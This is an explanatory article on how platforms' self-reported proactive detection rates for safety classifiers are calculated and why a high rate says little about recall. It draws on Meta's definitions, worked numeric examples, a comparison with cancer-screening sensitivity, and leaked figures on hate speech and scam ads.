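# What self-reported proactive detection rates show about AI safety classifiers

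## What is a proactive detection rate?

Online platforms remove content that breaks their rules. They find it mainly through user reports and through their own detection, which mostly relies on safety classifiers. A safety classifier is a model that scores how likely a piece of content, a request or an account is to break the rules. The proactive detection rate, or proactive rate, is the share of the content a company acted on that it found before any user reported it.

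The public usually sees the proactive detection rate as one high number. In February 2021, Facebook (2021) announced that its automated systems had found 97% of the hate speech it removed in the previous quarter before any human flagged it. Its parent company, Meta, still publishes such figures. Meta's *Integrity Reports, H1 2026* (2026) gives a rate of 92% for the 159 million scam ads it removed in 2025. The New Indian Express' *5.3 million child exploitation content pieces acted on in India* (2026) reports that Meta's worldwide rate was more than 97% for 33.2 million items of child sexual exploitation content.

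Facebook took down 26.9 million pieces of hate speech in that quarter. The 97% rate means that it found about 26.1 million of them before a user complained and about 800,000 afterwards. The rate doesn't account for hate speech that stayed up.

### Meta's formula and its rule for user reports

Meta's *Proactive rate*, the page on which the company defines the measure, gives this calculation for content on Facebook and Instagram:

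proactive rate = items found and acted on before users reported them ÷ all items acted on

The remainder is the share that users reported first, as Schultz and Rosen (2018) explained in *Understanding the Facebook Community Standards Enforcement Report* when Facebook first published the figures.

The rate depends heavily on what counts as a user report. Meta applies each report only to the specific thing the user reported. If a user reports a Page (the public profile of a business, a cause or a celebrity) and a reviewer finds 20 posts on it that break the rules, Meta counts all 20 as proactive finds, except any that users had also reported individually, even though a user's report led the reviewer to them. The Page itself doesn't enter the figures, because Meta publishes no count of the Pages it acts on. Schultz and Rosen conceded that this method was "not ideal" and wrote that Facebook had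 not yet found a better one. Meta's 2023 definition keeps the rule.

Meta has changed other parts of the method, as it records in *Corrections and adjustments*. Until late 2022, a post counted as proactive if Meta's systems detected it before the first user report, even if Meta removed it after that report. Since then, a post has counted only if Meta both found it and acted on it before anyone reported it. Meta said this change made no material difference to the numbers. A change in 2023 raised the proactive rate for several types of violation without requiring any classifier to improve. Meta had been treating comments under a reported post as reported too, but it now treats a comment as reported only when a user reports the comment itself.

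The denominator, actioned content, is everything the company removed, restricted or labelled under its rules, rightly or wrongly. According to Meta's *Content actioned*, removing a Facebook post with four photos adds five items to the total, one for the post and one for each photo, while removing an Instagram post adds one item however many photos it has. Meta also leaves out content and accounts that it blocks at the moment of creation. Counting these would add millions of items a day to its figures for spam and fake accounts.

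A large number of easy cases can dominate the rate. Meta gives the example of an attack in which spammers share 10 million posts with the same malicious link. If Meta would otherwise have removed 1 million pieces of spam, 800,000 of them before anyone reported them, its rate would have been 80%. Catching the 10 million posts before anyone reports them would raise the rate to 98%, even though the technology is the same.

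### One post's path through moderation

Suppose a Facebook post contains an insult that may or may not be hate speech. Meta checks posts against its rules when people publish them. According to Meta's *How enforcement technology works* (2022), one model predicts whether the post breaks a rule, and a separate system decides whether to delete it, demote it (show it to fewer people) or send it to a human reviewer. That decision depends on thresholds, the scores above which the system acts. The scores in the example below are invented.

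Suppose the classifier scores the post 0.97 out of 1, and the threshold for automatic removal is 0.95. Meta removes the post before anyone reports it and adds one item to both the numerator and the denominator.

If the post scored 0.70, it might go to human review instead. Meta ranks that queue by how harmful a post could be, how fast it is spreading and how likely it is to break the rules. If a reviewer removes the post before any user reports it, it counts in both the numerator and the denominator, just as an automatic removal would. If a user reports the post while it is still in the queue, it counts only in the denominator. The system may also demote a doubtful post but leave it up. Meta doesn't list demotion among its examples of actioned content, and Guy Rosen, then its vice president of integrity, has acknowledged that the proactive rate doesn't account for this work.

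At 0.20, nothing happens until a user reports the post. Meta resolves some user reports automatically, so a person may never look at it. If Meta removes the post, it counts only in the denominator, even if software made the decision. "Proactive" therefore does not mean "automated". Facebook's 2018 guide also counted violations that its own staff had found as proactive.

Some user reports get no review. Axios' *Facebook's content-review black hole* (2023) described a message in which Facebook told users it couldn't review their report because of high volume. A violating post that stays up is in neither the numerator nor the denominator, whether its report went unreviewed or nobody reported it.

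A user whose post is removed may appeal. Meta publishes the number of items that people appealed and the number it restored, which its *Sharing results* lists as separate measures next to the proactive rate. The overturn rate, a further measure, is the share of appeals that the company decides in the user's favour. The published formula for the proactive rate does not exclude restored posts. If the classifier wrongly removed the insult within seconds, the removal still counts as a proactive find.

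### The four outcomes and the basic measures

Every post ends up in one of four groups, depending on whether it broke the rules and whether the company acted on it. A true positive is a violation that the company acted on, and a false positive is a harmless post that it treated as a violation. A missed violation, also called a false negative, is a violating post on which nobody acted. The harmless posts that the company left alone are true negatives. Here is an invented platform with 100,000 posts:

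| | Violating | Harmless | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Company acted | 720 true positives | 80 false positives | 800 |
| Company did not act | 280 missed violations | 98,920 true negatives | 99,200 |
| Total | 1,000 | 99,000 | 100,000 |

Four standard measures come straight out of the table:

- Precision is the share of the system's catches that were real violations: 720 out of 800, or 90%.
- Recall is the share of all violations that the system caught: 720 out of 1,000, or 72%.
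- The false positive rate is the share of harmless posts that the system wrongly flagged: 80 out of 99,000, or about 0.08%.
- Prevalence is the share of all content that is violating: 1,000 out of 100,000, or 1%.

The same 80 mistakes look very different when measured by precision and by the false positive rate. One removal in ten was wrong, but fewer than one in a thousand harmless posts was removed, because harmless posts are far more common than violating ones. Meta now publishes its precision, which the *Community Standards Enforcement Report* (2026) put at around 91% on Facebook and 92% on Instagram at the end of the first half of 2026.

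A company can calculate prevalence over views instead of posts, as Meta does, so a post that a million people see counts a million times as much as one that a single person sees. The company can't label everything, so it estimates prevalence from a sample that reviewers label by hand.

If a platform raises its threshold, the score a post must reach before it is removed, it will usually remove fewer harmless posts but miss more violations. In *Hate Speech Prevalence Has Dropped by Almost 50% on Facebook*, Rosen defended a high threshold for automatic removal, arguing that a lower one would risk taking down posts by people describing or condemning hate speech they had encountered.

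The proactive rate can't be calculated from this table because it also depends on how many of the 800 posts in the top row the company acted on before a user reported them. If that number is 760, the proactive rate is 95%. The rate counts the 80 mistakes the same way as correct removals and excludes the 280 missed violations.

### The rise of Facebook's hate speech rate

A month before Facebook released its first enforcement report in May 2018, YouTube published the share of its removed videos that automated tools had flagged, according to the digital rights group EFF. Rosen (2018) summarised Facebook's report in *Facebook Publishes Enforcement Numbers for the First Time*. Facebook had found 96% of the nudity and sexual content it removed in early 2018 before anyone reported it. The figure for hate speech was 38%, and Rosen wrote that the technology for detecting it "still doesn't work that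 well".

Kantor, in *Measuring Our Progress Combating Hate Speech*, reported that Facebook's proactive detection rate for hate speech rose from 23.6% in the last quarter of 2017 to about 95% in 2020. The rate had reached 80.5% by late 2019. It was 97% at the end of 2020 and higher in 2021. Rosen (2021), in *Community Standards Enforcement Report, Second Quarter 2021*, reported rates over 90% in 12 of Facebook's 13 policy areas.

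Nearly all of the rise came from growth in proactive removals. In the first quarter of 2018, Facebook removed 2.5 million pieces of hate speech. At a proactive rate of 38%, it found about 950,000 of these first, and users reported about 1.5 million first. In the last quarter of 2020, Facebook found about 26.1 million first and users reported about 800,000 first. These comparisons are rough because Facebook changed how it counted content in 2018 and widened its definition of hate speech over the period. Still, removals that began with a user report seem to have fallen by about half, while proactive removals grew more than twenty-fold.

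### Why companies adopted it, and what it tracks

Facebook wanted to know how often its software took down bad content before anyone reported it, because early removal spares people from seeing it (Schultz 2018, *Hard Questions*). In 2016, according to Rosen, the vast majority of Facebook's removals started with user reports, but reports are a poor way to find violations. Kantor pointed out that people in places with low digital literacy may not know they can report a post, that users report rival sports teams and spoilers for TV shows, and that a post can reach a large audience before anyone reports it.

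Facebook's *An Update on How We Are Doing At Enforcing Our Community Standards* (2019) said that the proactive rate typically reflects how effective AI is in a policy area. But Schultz and Rosen had written a year earlier that it doesn't reflect how many violations the company failed to detect, and Meta's current definition carries the same caveat. The rate is better read as a fairly good measure of how much enforcement depends on user reports. Of the bullying and harassment Facebook acted on in early 2020, for instance, it found only 16% before users reported it. By the end of the year, that share was almost 49%. Whether a remark between two people is bullying often depends on their relationship, which a classifier has trouble judging, so it makes sense that Facebook relied on reports for bullying long after it had stopped doing so for nudity.

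On this reading, a fall in the rate isn't necessarily good or bad news. In the third quarter of 2022, Facebook's hate speech rate dropped from 95.6% to 90.2%. Rosen, quoted in Geek News Central's *Meta releases community standards enforcement* (2022), attributed the drop to the company making its AI more accurate, and so better at recognising, for example, joking insults between friends. Removals fell from 13.5 million to 10.6 million. But these figures also imply that removals following a user report rose from about 600,000 to about 1 million. If those had stayed level, the rate would have fallen only to about 94%. The more cautious system may also have left up some real hate speech, which users then had to report, but the published numbers aren't enough to confirm this or rule it out.

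The rate also depends on how users behave and how easy the company makes it to report content. *Meta avoids EU fine with two-click content reporting* (Stanciuc, 2026) reported on November 30, 2026 that Meta had settled a case under the Digital Services Act, the EU law that sets moderation and disclosure duties for online services, by agreeing to let EU users report illegal content in two clicks. The EU's tech chief said it had taken up to 20, according to CNA's *Meta avoids EU fine after pledge to make reporting illicit posts easier* (2026). If more people now report posts and Meta counts those notices as user reports, its proactive rate could fall even if its classifiers don't change. A clumsy reporting form has the opposite effect, raising the rate without any improvement in the classifiers.

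AI labs now use the same vocabulary. OpenAI's *Transparency & content moderation* (last updated in May 2026) lists "proactive detection" by classifiers, reasoning models and other automated systems alongside user reports and human review. The measure suits a chatbot even less than a social network, because nobody else sees a private conversation and a user who asks for something forbidden has little reason to report the answer. A lab's proactive rate could therefore be close to 100% whether its classifier was good or bad.

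## Why can the rate be high when most violations are missed?

Three letters make it easy to see how the rate can stay high however many violations the company misses. Let A be the number of violations that the company removes automatically before any user reports them, R the number it removes after user reports, and M the number of missed violations. Ignore false positives for now, and assume that the classifier made every find in A, although staff can make proactive finds too. Then:

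proactive rate = A ÷ (A + R)

classifier's recall = A ÷ (A + R + M)

Recall depends on M, the number of missed violations, but the proactive rate does not. If M doubles, recall falls and the proactive rate stays the same.

The classifier's recall equals the proactive rate multiplied by (A + R) ÷ (A + R + M), which is the share of all violations that the company acts on by any route. *Operationalizing content moderation "accuracy" in the Digital Services Act* (2023) treats that share as the recall of content moderation as a whole. Converting a proactive rate into recall therefore requires an estimate of the total number of violations, which is the number of posts multiplied by the prevalence of violations among them.

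### A worked example

Suppose users post 100,000 violations in a quarter. The company removes 4,850 of them automatically and another 150 after user reports. Its proactive detection rate is 97% (4,850 of 5,000 removals), but 95,000 violations are still up. These numbers are invented but plausible, since Facebook employees estimated that the company removed a low-single-digit percentage of hate speech posts, according to Fox Business' *Facebook says AI will clean up the platform*.

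The table shows how changing one thing at a time affects the rate. Upholding a report means agreeing that the post breaks the rules and removing it.

| Case | Automatic removals | Removals after reports | Missed violations | Proactive rate | Classifier's recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting case | 4,850 | 150 | 95,000 | 97.0% | 4.85% |
| Company upholds only 50 reports | 4,850 | 50 | 95,100 | 99.0% | 4.85% |
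| Company upholds 300 reports | 4,850 | 300 | 94,850 | 94.2% | 4.85% |
| Classifier also removes 5,000 harmless posts | 9,850 | 150 | 95,000 | 98.5% | 4.85% |
| Classifier catches twice as many violations | 9,700 | about 142 | about 90,158 | 98.6% | 9.7% |
| Users report every violation the classifier left up, and the company upholds every report | 4,850 | 95,150 | 0 | 4.85% | 4.85% |

The rate can change while the classifier stays the same. If a company gets worse at handling reports and upholds 50 instead of 150, it leaves 100 more violations up and its rate rises to 99%. If it gets better and upholds 300, its rate falls to about 94%.

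The 5,000 wrongful removals raise the rate to 98.5%, because they count as proactive finds. This case is extreme, since more than half of the automatic removals are now mistakes. Meta puts its precision on Facebook at about 91%. At that precision, 4,850 correct removals would come with about 480 wrongful ones, which would raise the rate only from 97% to 97.3%. But when the rate is already this high, a real improvement can also raise it by only a few tenths of a point. Even a classifier that caught twice as many violations would raise the rate by just 1.6 points, about as much as the 5,000 mistakes did, assuming that users kept reporting the remaining violations as often as before.

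The rate depends only on the ratio of automatic catches (A) to upheld reports (R), which is about 32 to 1 in the starting case. Halving R doubles that ratio, just as doubling A does, and is much easier.

### Why so few missed posts come back as reports

The classifier in the starting case left 95,150 violations up, and only 150 of them, or one in 634, came down after a report. The share can be this low because a violation has to pass several steps before a report leads to its removal, and the shares that pass each step multiply. Suppose half of the violating posts reach somebody who would object to them, one in 50 of those posts draws a report, the company reviews half of the reports, and it upholds a third of those it reviews. Then one violation in 600 comes down this way. These shares are invented too, but none is far-fetched.

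People who see a violation often don't report it. *Incorporating Procedural Fairness in Flag Submissions on Social Media Platforms* (2024) calls them "silent bystanders". It also points out that some people report posts to express a political objection, join a coordinated campaign or pursue a grudge. A company therefore can't uphold every report, and a low share of upheld reports isn't in itself a sign of bad faith.

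Companies may also leave user reports unreviewed. In March 2020, when it was short of moderators, Facebook began telling users that nobody could review their report. Axios found the message still in use three years later for reports that automated tools had rated as lower risk. If the tool that ranks reports fails to recognise the same violations as the classifier, it will give those posts low priority, and reports will reveal less about what the classifier missed. *Accounting for Trust and Safety* (Agarwal, Sohi and Cornelison, 2026), a theoretical paper from Meta, raises a related concern about appeals and audits: when the automated system, the people who review its decisions and the auditors all misread a rule in the same way, their agreement makes the system look more accurate than it is.

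### Other things that move the rate

Facebook's 2022 figures for bullying and harassment show why a rise in the proactive rate is hard to interpret. Bickert (2022), in *Community Standards Enforcement Report, Second Quarter 2022*, linked an increase from 67% to 76.8% in a single quarter to improvements in the company's AI. Meanwhile, the number of items Facebook acted on fell from 9.5 million to 8.2 million. These figures imply that Facebook found about 6.4 million items before users reported them in the earlier quarter and about 6.3 million in the later one. The rate rose because the number of items acted on after a user report fell from about 3.1 million to 1.9 million. On Instagram, the rate rose from 83.8% to 87.4% even though the number of items found before a user report fell from about 5.9 million to 5.3 million.

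The classifiers may still have improved. If people posted less bullying, a better classifier could catch the same number of posts as before and leave fewer for users to report. But the prevalence of bullying on Facebook hardly changed, from 0.09% of views to between 0.08% and 0.09%. Alternatively, users may have reported less, or Facebook may have upheld fewer of their reports. The published numbers are consistent with any of these explanations.

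A company has a good deal of control over R because it can make reporting harder or easier. Fox Business, summarising documents reviewed by The Wall Street Journal, reported that around 2019 Facebook cut the time its reviewers spent on users' hate speech complaints and made other changes that reduced the number of complaints. The company came to depend more on AI, and its public statistics made the AI look more successful than it was. Facebook may have only wanted to save reviewers' time, but the effect on the rate would be the same whatever its motive.

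A reporting form that is hard to use can also raise the rate. Before Meta agreed to the two-click form in the EU, the European Commission had preliminarily found that Facebook and Instagram put unnecessary steps in the way of users who wanted to flag illegal content. SCL's *European Commission finds TikTok and Meta in breach of their transparency obligations* says the findings also covered "dark patterns", meaning designs that steer or confuse users. In the worked example, if the form put off two-thirds of the people whose reports the company would have upheld, the rate would rise from 97% to 99%.

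The rate can also fall because a company decides to rely more on user reports. In January 2025, Meta announced that it would rely more on user reports before acting on less severe violations, and it raised the thresholds of its automated systems. The share of content it found first then fell across a range of policy areas, according to Meta's *Integrity Reports, First Quarter 2025* (2025). Meta estimated that it had halved its enforcement mistakes in the United States over the same period. It also reported that prevalence stayed about level for most types of violation, with small increases for bullying and for violent content on Facebook. The rate dropped because Meta changed its policy, so the drop shouldn't be read as a failure of the technology.

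A burst of identical spam can raise the rate even if the classifier gets no better at recognising anything else. Meta gives the example of 10 million posts with the same malicious link, but a smaller burst has the same effect. If spammers in the worked example also post 10,000 copies of one link and the classifier blocks them all, the rate rises from 97% to 99%. Recall also rises, from 4.85% to 13.5%, because these easy cases count towards it too. Both figures drop back when the attack ends.

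Attacks on this scale do occur. Facebook disabled 1.2 billion fake accounts in the last quarter of 2018 and 2.19 billion in the next, and it attributed the increase to automated attempts to create many accounts at once. The counts can also be too low. In 2019, the company disclosed that one of its systems, which mainly handled posts with links, hadn't logged certain removals when nobody tried to view the post within a week of its creation. It couldn't work out how many were missing, so it described its published spam figures, including the proactive rate, as minimum estimates.

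The rate can be high because it pools violations that are easy to detect with ones that are hard. In the first quarter of 2025, Facebook removed 366 million pieces of spam and acted on 3.4 million pieces of hateful content, according to Engadget's *Facebook sees rise in violent content and harassment after policy changes*. If Facebook had found 99% of the spam before users reported it and none of the hateful content, a single rate for both would still be about 98%. Any company that publishes one rate for all its rules has this problem. Meta avoids it by publishing a separate rate for each policy area.

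Splitting the figure by policy area helps only partly, because detection also varies within each area. Hate speech, for example, appears in many languages and includes both well-known slurs, which software finds easily, and insults that depend on context, which are often harder to find. Agarwal and colleagues recommend calculating such figures separately for each combination of policy area, market, language, product, model version, enforcement path and period, because comparing numbers across these divisions produces false findings.

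**Counting items instead of harm.** Each removal counts once, regardless of how serious the violation was or how many people saw it. Posts that users report have necessarily been seen already. Suppose that each of the 4,850 posts in the automatic group had 10 views before it came down and each of the 150 reported posts had 10,000. The company found 97% of the posts first, but those posts account for only about 3% of the views.

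A classifier's find also counts as proactive if many people saw the post first, as long as none of them reported it. For example, a post could spread for a week among people who like it before the classifier catches it. Meta acknowledges in its definition that the rate doesn't show how long detection took or how many people saw the content in the meantime. It adds that even the few percent that users report first can do significant harm.

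Meta tightened its definition of a proactive find in late 2022 and reported no material difference to the figures. Rosen (2023) described the effect a little differently in *Integrity and Transparency Reports, Fourth Quarter 2022*, writing that the company was seeing "several shifts" in the rates across different areas. He said that only the measurement had changed, not Meta's approach to finding violations. A chart of the rate alone won't show the new definition, so anyone comparing rates across that date needs to know about it.

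### When the rate comes close to recall

In one situation the proactive rate does approximate the classifier's recall. Call the classifier's recall r, and let s be the share of the violations it leaves up that users later report and the company upholds. Then:

proactive rate = r ÷ (r + s × (1 − r))

If s is 1, every violation the classifier left up comes down after a report. M is then zero and the rate equals r. The last row of the table shows this case, with the rate and recall both at 4.85%.

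The approximation quickly gets worse as s falls. With the same classifier, the rate is 9% if half of the remaining violations come back as upheld reports, 34% if a tenth do, 84% if one in a hundred does and 97% if one in 634 does. A classifier that caught 97% of violations would also have a rate of 97% if users reported all the rest. A published rate of 97% could therefore come from an excellent classifier or from a poor one whose misses are rarely reported.

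s is probably much closer to 1 for some types of violation than for others. Someone who loses money to a scam has a reason to report it, but members of a private group who share the same hatred have no reason to report each other. A rate that is tolerable evidence about scams could therefore be worthless for that group. The company could treat its rate as recall only if it also waited long enough for reports to come in and made few wrongful removals.

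### How cancer screening uses the same ratio

Doctors have used almost the same formula for decades, and with better reason. A mammography programme invites women for a breast X-ray about every two years. Its programme sensitivity, the medical term for this kind of recall, is the number of cancers found at screening divided by the sum of those cancers and interval cancers, which doctors diagnose after a clear screening result and before the next scheduled screening. Cancers found at screening correspond to A, interval cancers to R, and cancers that stay hidden to M.

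Heinze, Czwikla and colleagues (2023), in *German mammography screening program*, calculated the figure from a large German health insurer's records of almost 2 million screening examinations from 2010 to 2016. They followed the women for two years after each examination. They counted a breast cancer as found at screening if the woman's records contained the code for the case conference that doctors hold after a suspicious screening result, and they counted all other new cases as interval cancers. By this count, screening found 10,916 cancers, about 72% of the total, and the other 4,158 were interval cancers. After adjustment for age, the yearly figures ranged from 69.9% to 71.7%.

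The ratio works much better here because missed cancers tend to be found later. A growing tumour eventually causes symptoms, the patient has a strong reason to see a doctor, and the diagnosis enters a record that the screening programme doesn't control. *A simple way to measure the burden of interval cancers* (Andersen, Törnberg and colleagues, 2014) reviewed European programmes. In most of them, researchers found the interval cancers by checking regional or national cancer registers, which they regarded as complete. If only one in 634 of the German interval cancers had been found, as with the violations in the worked example, the programme's sensitivity would have appeared to be 99.9%.

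Even so, the ratio can mislead in both directions. Some interval cancers are tumours that developed after the screening, so counting them as misses makes the programme look worse than it was. In the Girona region of Spain, *Evaluation of the interval cancer rate and its determinants* classified 22 interval cancers. Twelve had developed since the screening, three were clear misses, and the rest had been invisible on the X-ray or had shown only minimal signs.

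More often, the concern is that the ratio makes the programme look better than it is. Some slow-growing cancers wouldn't cause symptoms within two years, and a few never would, in which case finding them is called overdiagnosis. Detecting such a cancer counts as a success, but missing it may never show up as a failure.

Researchers can avoid this problem by estimating how many cancers would have appeared without screening and checking what share still appeared as interval cancers. Castiglione, Visioli and colleagues (2007) did this for a bowel cancer test in Florence in *Sensitivity of latex agglutination faecal occult blood test*. Screening had found 65 cancers, and 16 more had appeared within two years of a negative test, so the usual ratio gave a sensitivity of about 80%. But based on the local cancer register, about 61 cancers would have appeared over the follow-up period without screening.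 The 16 interval cancers were 26% of that number, which puts the sensitivity at about 74%.

The choice of method can change which test looks better. *Sensitivity and specificity of lung cancer screening using chest low-dose computed tomography* (Toyoda, Nakayama and colleagues, 2008) compared CT scans with ordinary chest X-rays in Osaka. CT scans had the higher sensitivity by the usual ratio, 88.9% against 78.3%, but the lower sensitivity by the method based on expected cancers, 79.5% against 86.5%. The numbers of cancers were small and neither difference was statistically significant, so this doesn't show that X-rays are better. But the CT scans found 13 cancers among non-smokers, in whom the researchers expected fewer than two, which suggests that many of the extra finds were slow-growing cancers that might never have caused symptoms. A rough equivalent in content moderation is posts that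 break a rule but that nobody would have looked at. Removing them adds to A, even though leaving them up would have added almost nothing to R.

Andersen and colleagues also found that interval cancers made up 10% to 28% of all cancers after women's first screenings but 22% to 37% after later ones, because a first screening clears a backlog of existing cases. Similarly, a platform that runs a new classifier over years of old posts would probably have a high proactive rate at first and a lower one once the backlog is gone.

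Doctors still use the ratio despite these problems. European guidelines recommend it for bowel cancer screening, according to *Future Prospects of Colorectal Cancer Screening*, even though it can overestimate sensitivity. The alternative requires an estimate of how many cancers there would be without screening, and Andersen and colleagues argue that this gets harder to make the longer a programme has been running. Doctors can accept an imperfect ratio because a large share of the cancers they miss are diagnosed later, whereas a platform can't count on finding out about the violations it misses.

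### What the rate is still good for

The proactive rate does matter to the people whom violations hurt, because when it is high, a smaller share of removals depends on users seeing and reporting abuse. Imagine two platforms with the same number of abusive posts, each of which removes 5,000. One finds 4,850 of them itself, while the other finds 150 and removes the rest after users report them. Both leave the same number of posts up, but on the second platform, users had to report 4,850 posts before they came down, and the person reporting was often the target. A high rate can also be a sign of speed, since a post removed before anyone reports it may have come down early, but the company would have to publish removal times or view counts to establish that.

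Meta has also disclosed the main limitation, in its caveats about undetected violations. When leaked documents put the company's record on hate speech in the news in 2021, Rosen complained that people were misconstruing the rate. His complaint had some merit, but Meta is partly to blame because it also calls the rate "an indicator of how effectively we detect violations" in its definition, and readers could reasonably take that to mean recall.

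The proactive rate is also useful as an upper limit on the classifier's recall, though this use gets less attention. Every upheld report of a post that the classifier left up is a known miss, and the total number of misses must be at least as large as the number of known ones. Agarwal and colleagues show that confirmed reports therefore limit recall however few violations users report, though the limit is loose if they report few. In the notation used here, recall can't be higher than A ÷ (A + R), which is the proactive rate. Wrongful automatic removals only raise this limit, but wrongly upheld reports could make it too low, so the calculation needs an allowance for them.

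A ceiling of 97% rules out almost nothing, but a low ceiling is informative. Facebook's rate of 16% for bullying in early 2020 means that its systems can't have caught much more than 16% of all the bullying on the platform before users reported it, no matter how many violations nobody reported. Even if a quarter of the removals that followed user reports were mistakes, the ceiling would rise only to about 20%.

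## What have leaks and required disclosures shown about platforms with high rates?

### Hate speech on Facebook

In March 2021, a month after Facebook announced its 97% rate for hate speech, a team of its employees estimated that its automated systems were removing posts that accounted for only 3% to 5% of hate speech views on the platform. The team estimated 0.6% for content that broke the rules on violence and incitement. The Wall Street Journal published these figures that October.

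The figures came from internal documents that Frances Haugen, a product manager at Facebook, copied before she left the company in May 2021. Her lawyers filed at least eight complaints with the Securities and Exchange Commission, the US markets regulator, alleging that Facebook had misled investors.

It isn't clear whether the estimates refer to posts or to views. In mid-2019, a senior engineer put the share at about 2%, which the Journal described as a share of the views of hate speech. But according to CBS News' *Whistleblower's SEC complaint*, a passage in one of Haugen's complaints, apparently from the same note, says that Facebook acted on about 2% of "the hate speech on the platform". Another document put deletions at less than 5% of all hate speech posted, and its author called even that optimistic. TheWrap's *Facebook Whistleblower Is Ex-Product Manager* quotes the 3% to 5% estimate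 as a share of "hate", without mentioning views.

The unit matters because a post that Facebook removes within seconds has almost no views. If the estimates count the views that posts had already received, the fastest removals barely affect them, and the system could be removing a larger share of posts than of views. But the estimate that refers to posts is also below 5%, so the choice of unit probably doesn't explain much of the gap.

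The 97% and the 3% to 5% can both be right, because the first is a share of what Facebook removed and the second is a share of all hate speech. Facebook removed 26.9 million pieces of hate speech in the last quarter of 2020. If that was 3% to 5% of the total, users posted roughly 540 million to 900 million pieces. Of the pieces Facebook didn't find first, it removed at most about one in 600 after a user report. This calculation is rough because it treats the 3% to 5% estimate as a share of posts, when it may refer to views.

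The two measures also moved very differently. Between 2019 and early 2021, the proactive rate for hate speech rose from about 80% to 97%, leaving almost no room for further increase. Over roughly the same period, the internal estimate rose from 2% to between 3% and 5%. It may really have doubled, but at least 95% of the problem remained. The engineer who wrote the 2019 note thought Facebook would struggle to get beyond 10% to 20% in the short to medium term without a major change in strategy. He also doubted it would ever have a model that caught a majority of harmful content in sensitive areas.

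A platform with a high worldwide rate can also have almost no detection in some places. According to Haugen's complaints, Facebook had no classifiers for Hindi and Bengali, so it left much of the anti-Muslim content in those languages unflagged. The rate of action against hate speech in Afghanistan was "worryingly low", according to an internal study.

### Rosen's reply

Rosen replied that the leaked figures gave too narrow a picture of Facebook's work. He said people should judge the company by the prevalence of hate speech, which Facebook put at 0.05% of views, down by almost half over the previous three quarters. He also said removal is only one of Facebook's tools. When its systems flag a post as possible hate speech, but not with enough confidence to delete it, Facebook can demote the post or stop recommending the groups and accounts that often share such material.

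The second point is a fair objection to using the 3% to 5% as a measure of everything Facebook did. A post that Facebook demotes may reach a small fraction of its potential audience, yet it counts as a failure in a measure based only on removals. But a demoted post stays up, and according to the documents, the account that posted it went unpunished.

Prevalence is the share of viewed content that is hate speech, whereas the leaked estimates were of the share of hate speech that Facebook removes. Prevalence can be low even if Facebook removes very little hate speech, because most content is something else. A figure of 0.05% therefore neither confirms nor refutes the employees' estimates. Rosen's post gave no alternative estimate of the share removed, though he conceded that the proactive rate "doesn't tell us what we are missing".

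### Scams on Meta's platforms

Meta removed 159 million scam ads in 2025 with a proactive rate of 92%, which means it found about 146 million of them before anyone reported them and removed the other 13 million after a report.

Four months before Meta published those numbers, Jeff Horwitz of Reuters had reported on a set of internal documents about fraud on its platforms. His investigation, which The Pulitzer Prizes reproduces among its winning work, includes three figures that people might be tempted to set against the 92%. Each measures something different:

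| Figure | Period | What it covers |
|---|---|---|
| 92% found before a report | 2025 | Scam ads that Meta removed |
| 15 billion a day | Document from December 2024 | Times that Meta showed users a "higher risk" scam ad |
| 95% certainty | Reported in November 2025 | Threshold for banning an advertiser |
| 96% ignored or wrongly rejected | 2023 | Valid user reports of scam messages on Facebook and Instagram |

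The 159 million and 15 billion figures aren't directly comparable, because the first counts ads and the second appears to count showings, and Meta can show one ad millions of times. The documents suggest that exposure to scam ads was very high at the end of 2024, which a count of removals doesn't measure. According to the documents, there were also 22 billion attempts a day at unpaid scams, such as fake classified listings and hoax dating profiles, which the 92% doesn't cover.

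Meta's systems estimate how likely an advertiser is to be committing fraud. According to the documents, the company bans the advertiser only if that estimate reaches 95%. Below the threshold, a suspected scammer can keep advertising but has to pay more, through what Meta calls "penalty bids", to win the auctions that decide which ads people see. Andy Stone, a Meta spokesman, said the aim was to make suspicious advertisers less competitive, and that in tests, scam reports declined and ad revenue fell slightly.

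If the system's estimates are well calibrated, four out of five advertisers with a score of 80% are fraudsters, and Meta lets all five keep advertising. The high threshold protects honest businesses from wrongful bans, but it also lets through many violations that the system has detected. Reuters reported that much of the fraud came from advertisers that Meta's warning systems had flagged.

Even advertisers that Meta had caught could often keep advertising. Meta blocked small advertisers only after they had at least eight flags for financial fraud, according to a 2024 document, and some big spenders accumulated more than 500 strikes without losing their accounts.

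In 2023, Meta's safety staff estimated that users were filing about 100,000 valid reports a week about fraudsters who had messaged them. The company ignored or wrongly rejected 96% of these reports and aimed to dismiss no more than 75% in the future.

Wrongly rejecting a valid report doesn't lower the proactive rate, because the rate counts only content that Meta acts on. Reuters gave no equivalent figure for ads, and Meta may have handled those reports much better. But suppose that in 2025 it upheld only 4% of valid reports of scam ads, and that each report concerned a different ad. The 13 million ads it removed after reports would then be 4% of about 325 million that it should have removed. Removing all of them would have lowered the proactive rate from 92% to about 32%.

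What Meta counts as a scam also affects the figures. In autumn 2024, police in Singapore gave the company 146 examples of scams aimed at people there. Meta's staff concluded that only 23% broke its rules. The others, which included promotions for fake concert tickets and offers of 80% off a designer brand, violated "the spirit of the policy, but not the letter". A perfect classifier trained on Meta's rules would have left those up without lowering its recall or its proactive rate.

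Horwitz and Engen Tham's later story about Meta's Chinese advertisers is a closer comparison because it covers ads in 2024 and 2025. Meta calculated that 19% of its advertising revenue from China came from scams, illegal gambling, pornography and other banned content. A dedicated team cut this to 9% during the second half of 2024. Meta then disbanded the team, and by mid-2025 the share was back to about 16%. Stone said that the team was always meant to be temporary, and that over 18 months Meta's systems had blocked or removed 46 million ads from its Chinese partners, usually before users saw them. Meta could catch tens of millions of ads early and still get about a sixth of its advertising revenue from China from banned ads.

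Stone said the documents gave "a selective view that distorts Meta's approach to fraud and scams". His most specific objection was to another number, an internal projection that scams and banned goods would bring in about 10% of Meta's revenue in 2024. He called this "rough and overly-inclusive", saying it included many legitimate ads, but declined to give Reuters a corrected figure. Other internal estimates would also be too high if they counted legitimate ads in the same way.

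He also pointed out that user reports of scam ads had fallen by 58% over the previous 18 months. The fall could well reflect real progress, but Platformer's *Meta has a scam problem* questioned how much weight it deserves, since Meta had been failing to act on valid reports and people may stop reporting if nothing happens. Platformer noted that no platform publishes the prevalence of scams, the figure that would help most here. When Meta released the 92% figure, it promised more comprehensive data on scams in future reports.

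### Recall in the EU's required reports

The DSA requires platforms to publish figures on the accuracy of their automated moderation. The first reports in a common format came out in February 2026, according to the European Commission's *How the Digital Services Act enhances transparency online*, and a second round followed in August. The first round covered July to December 2025 for the largest platforms. *Disarranged Harmonization of Transparency Reporting by Social Media Platforms* (Trujillo, Tessa and Cresci, 2026) collects the accuracy, precision and recall that eight of these platforms reported.

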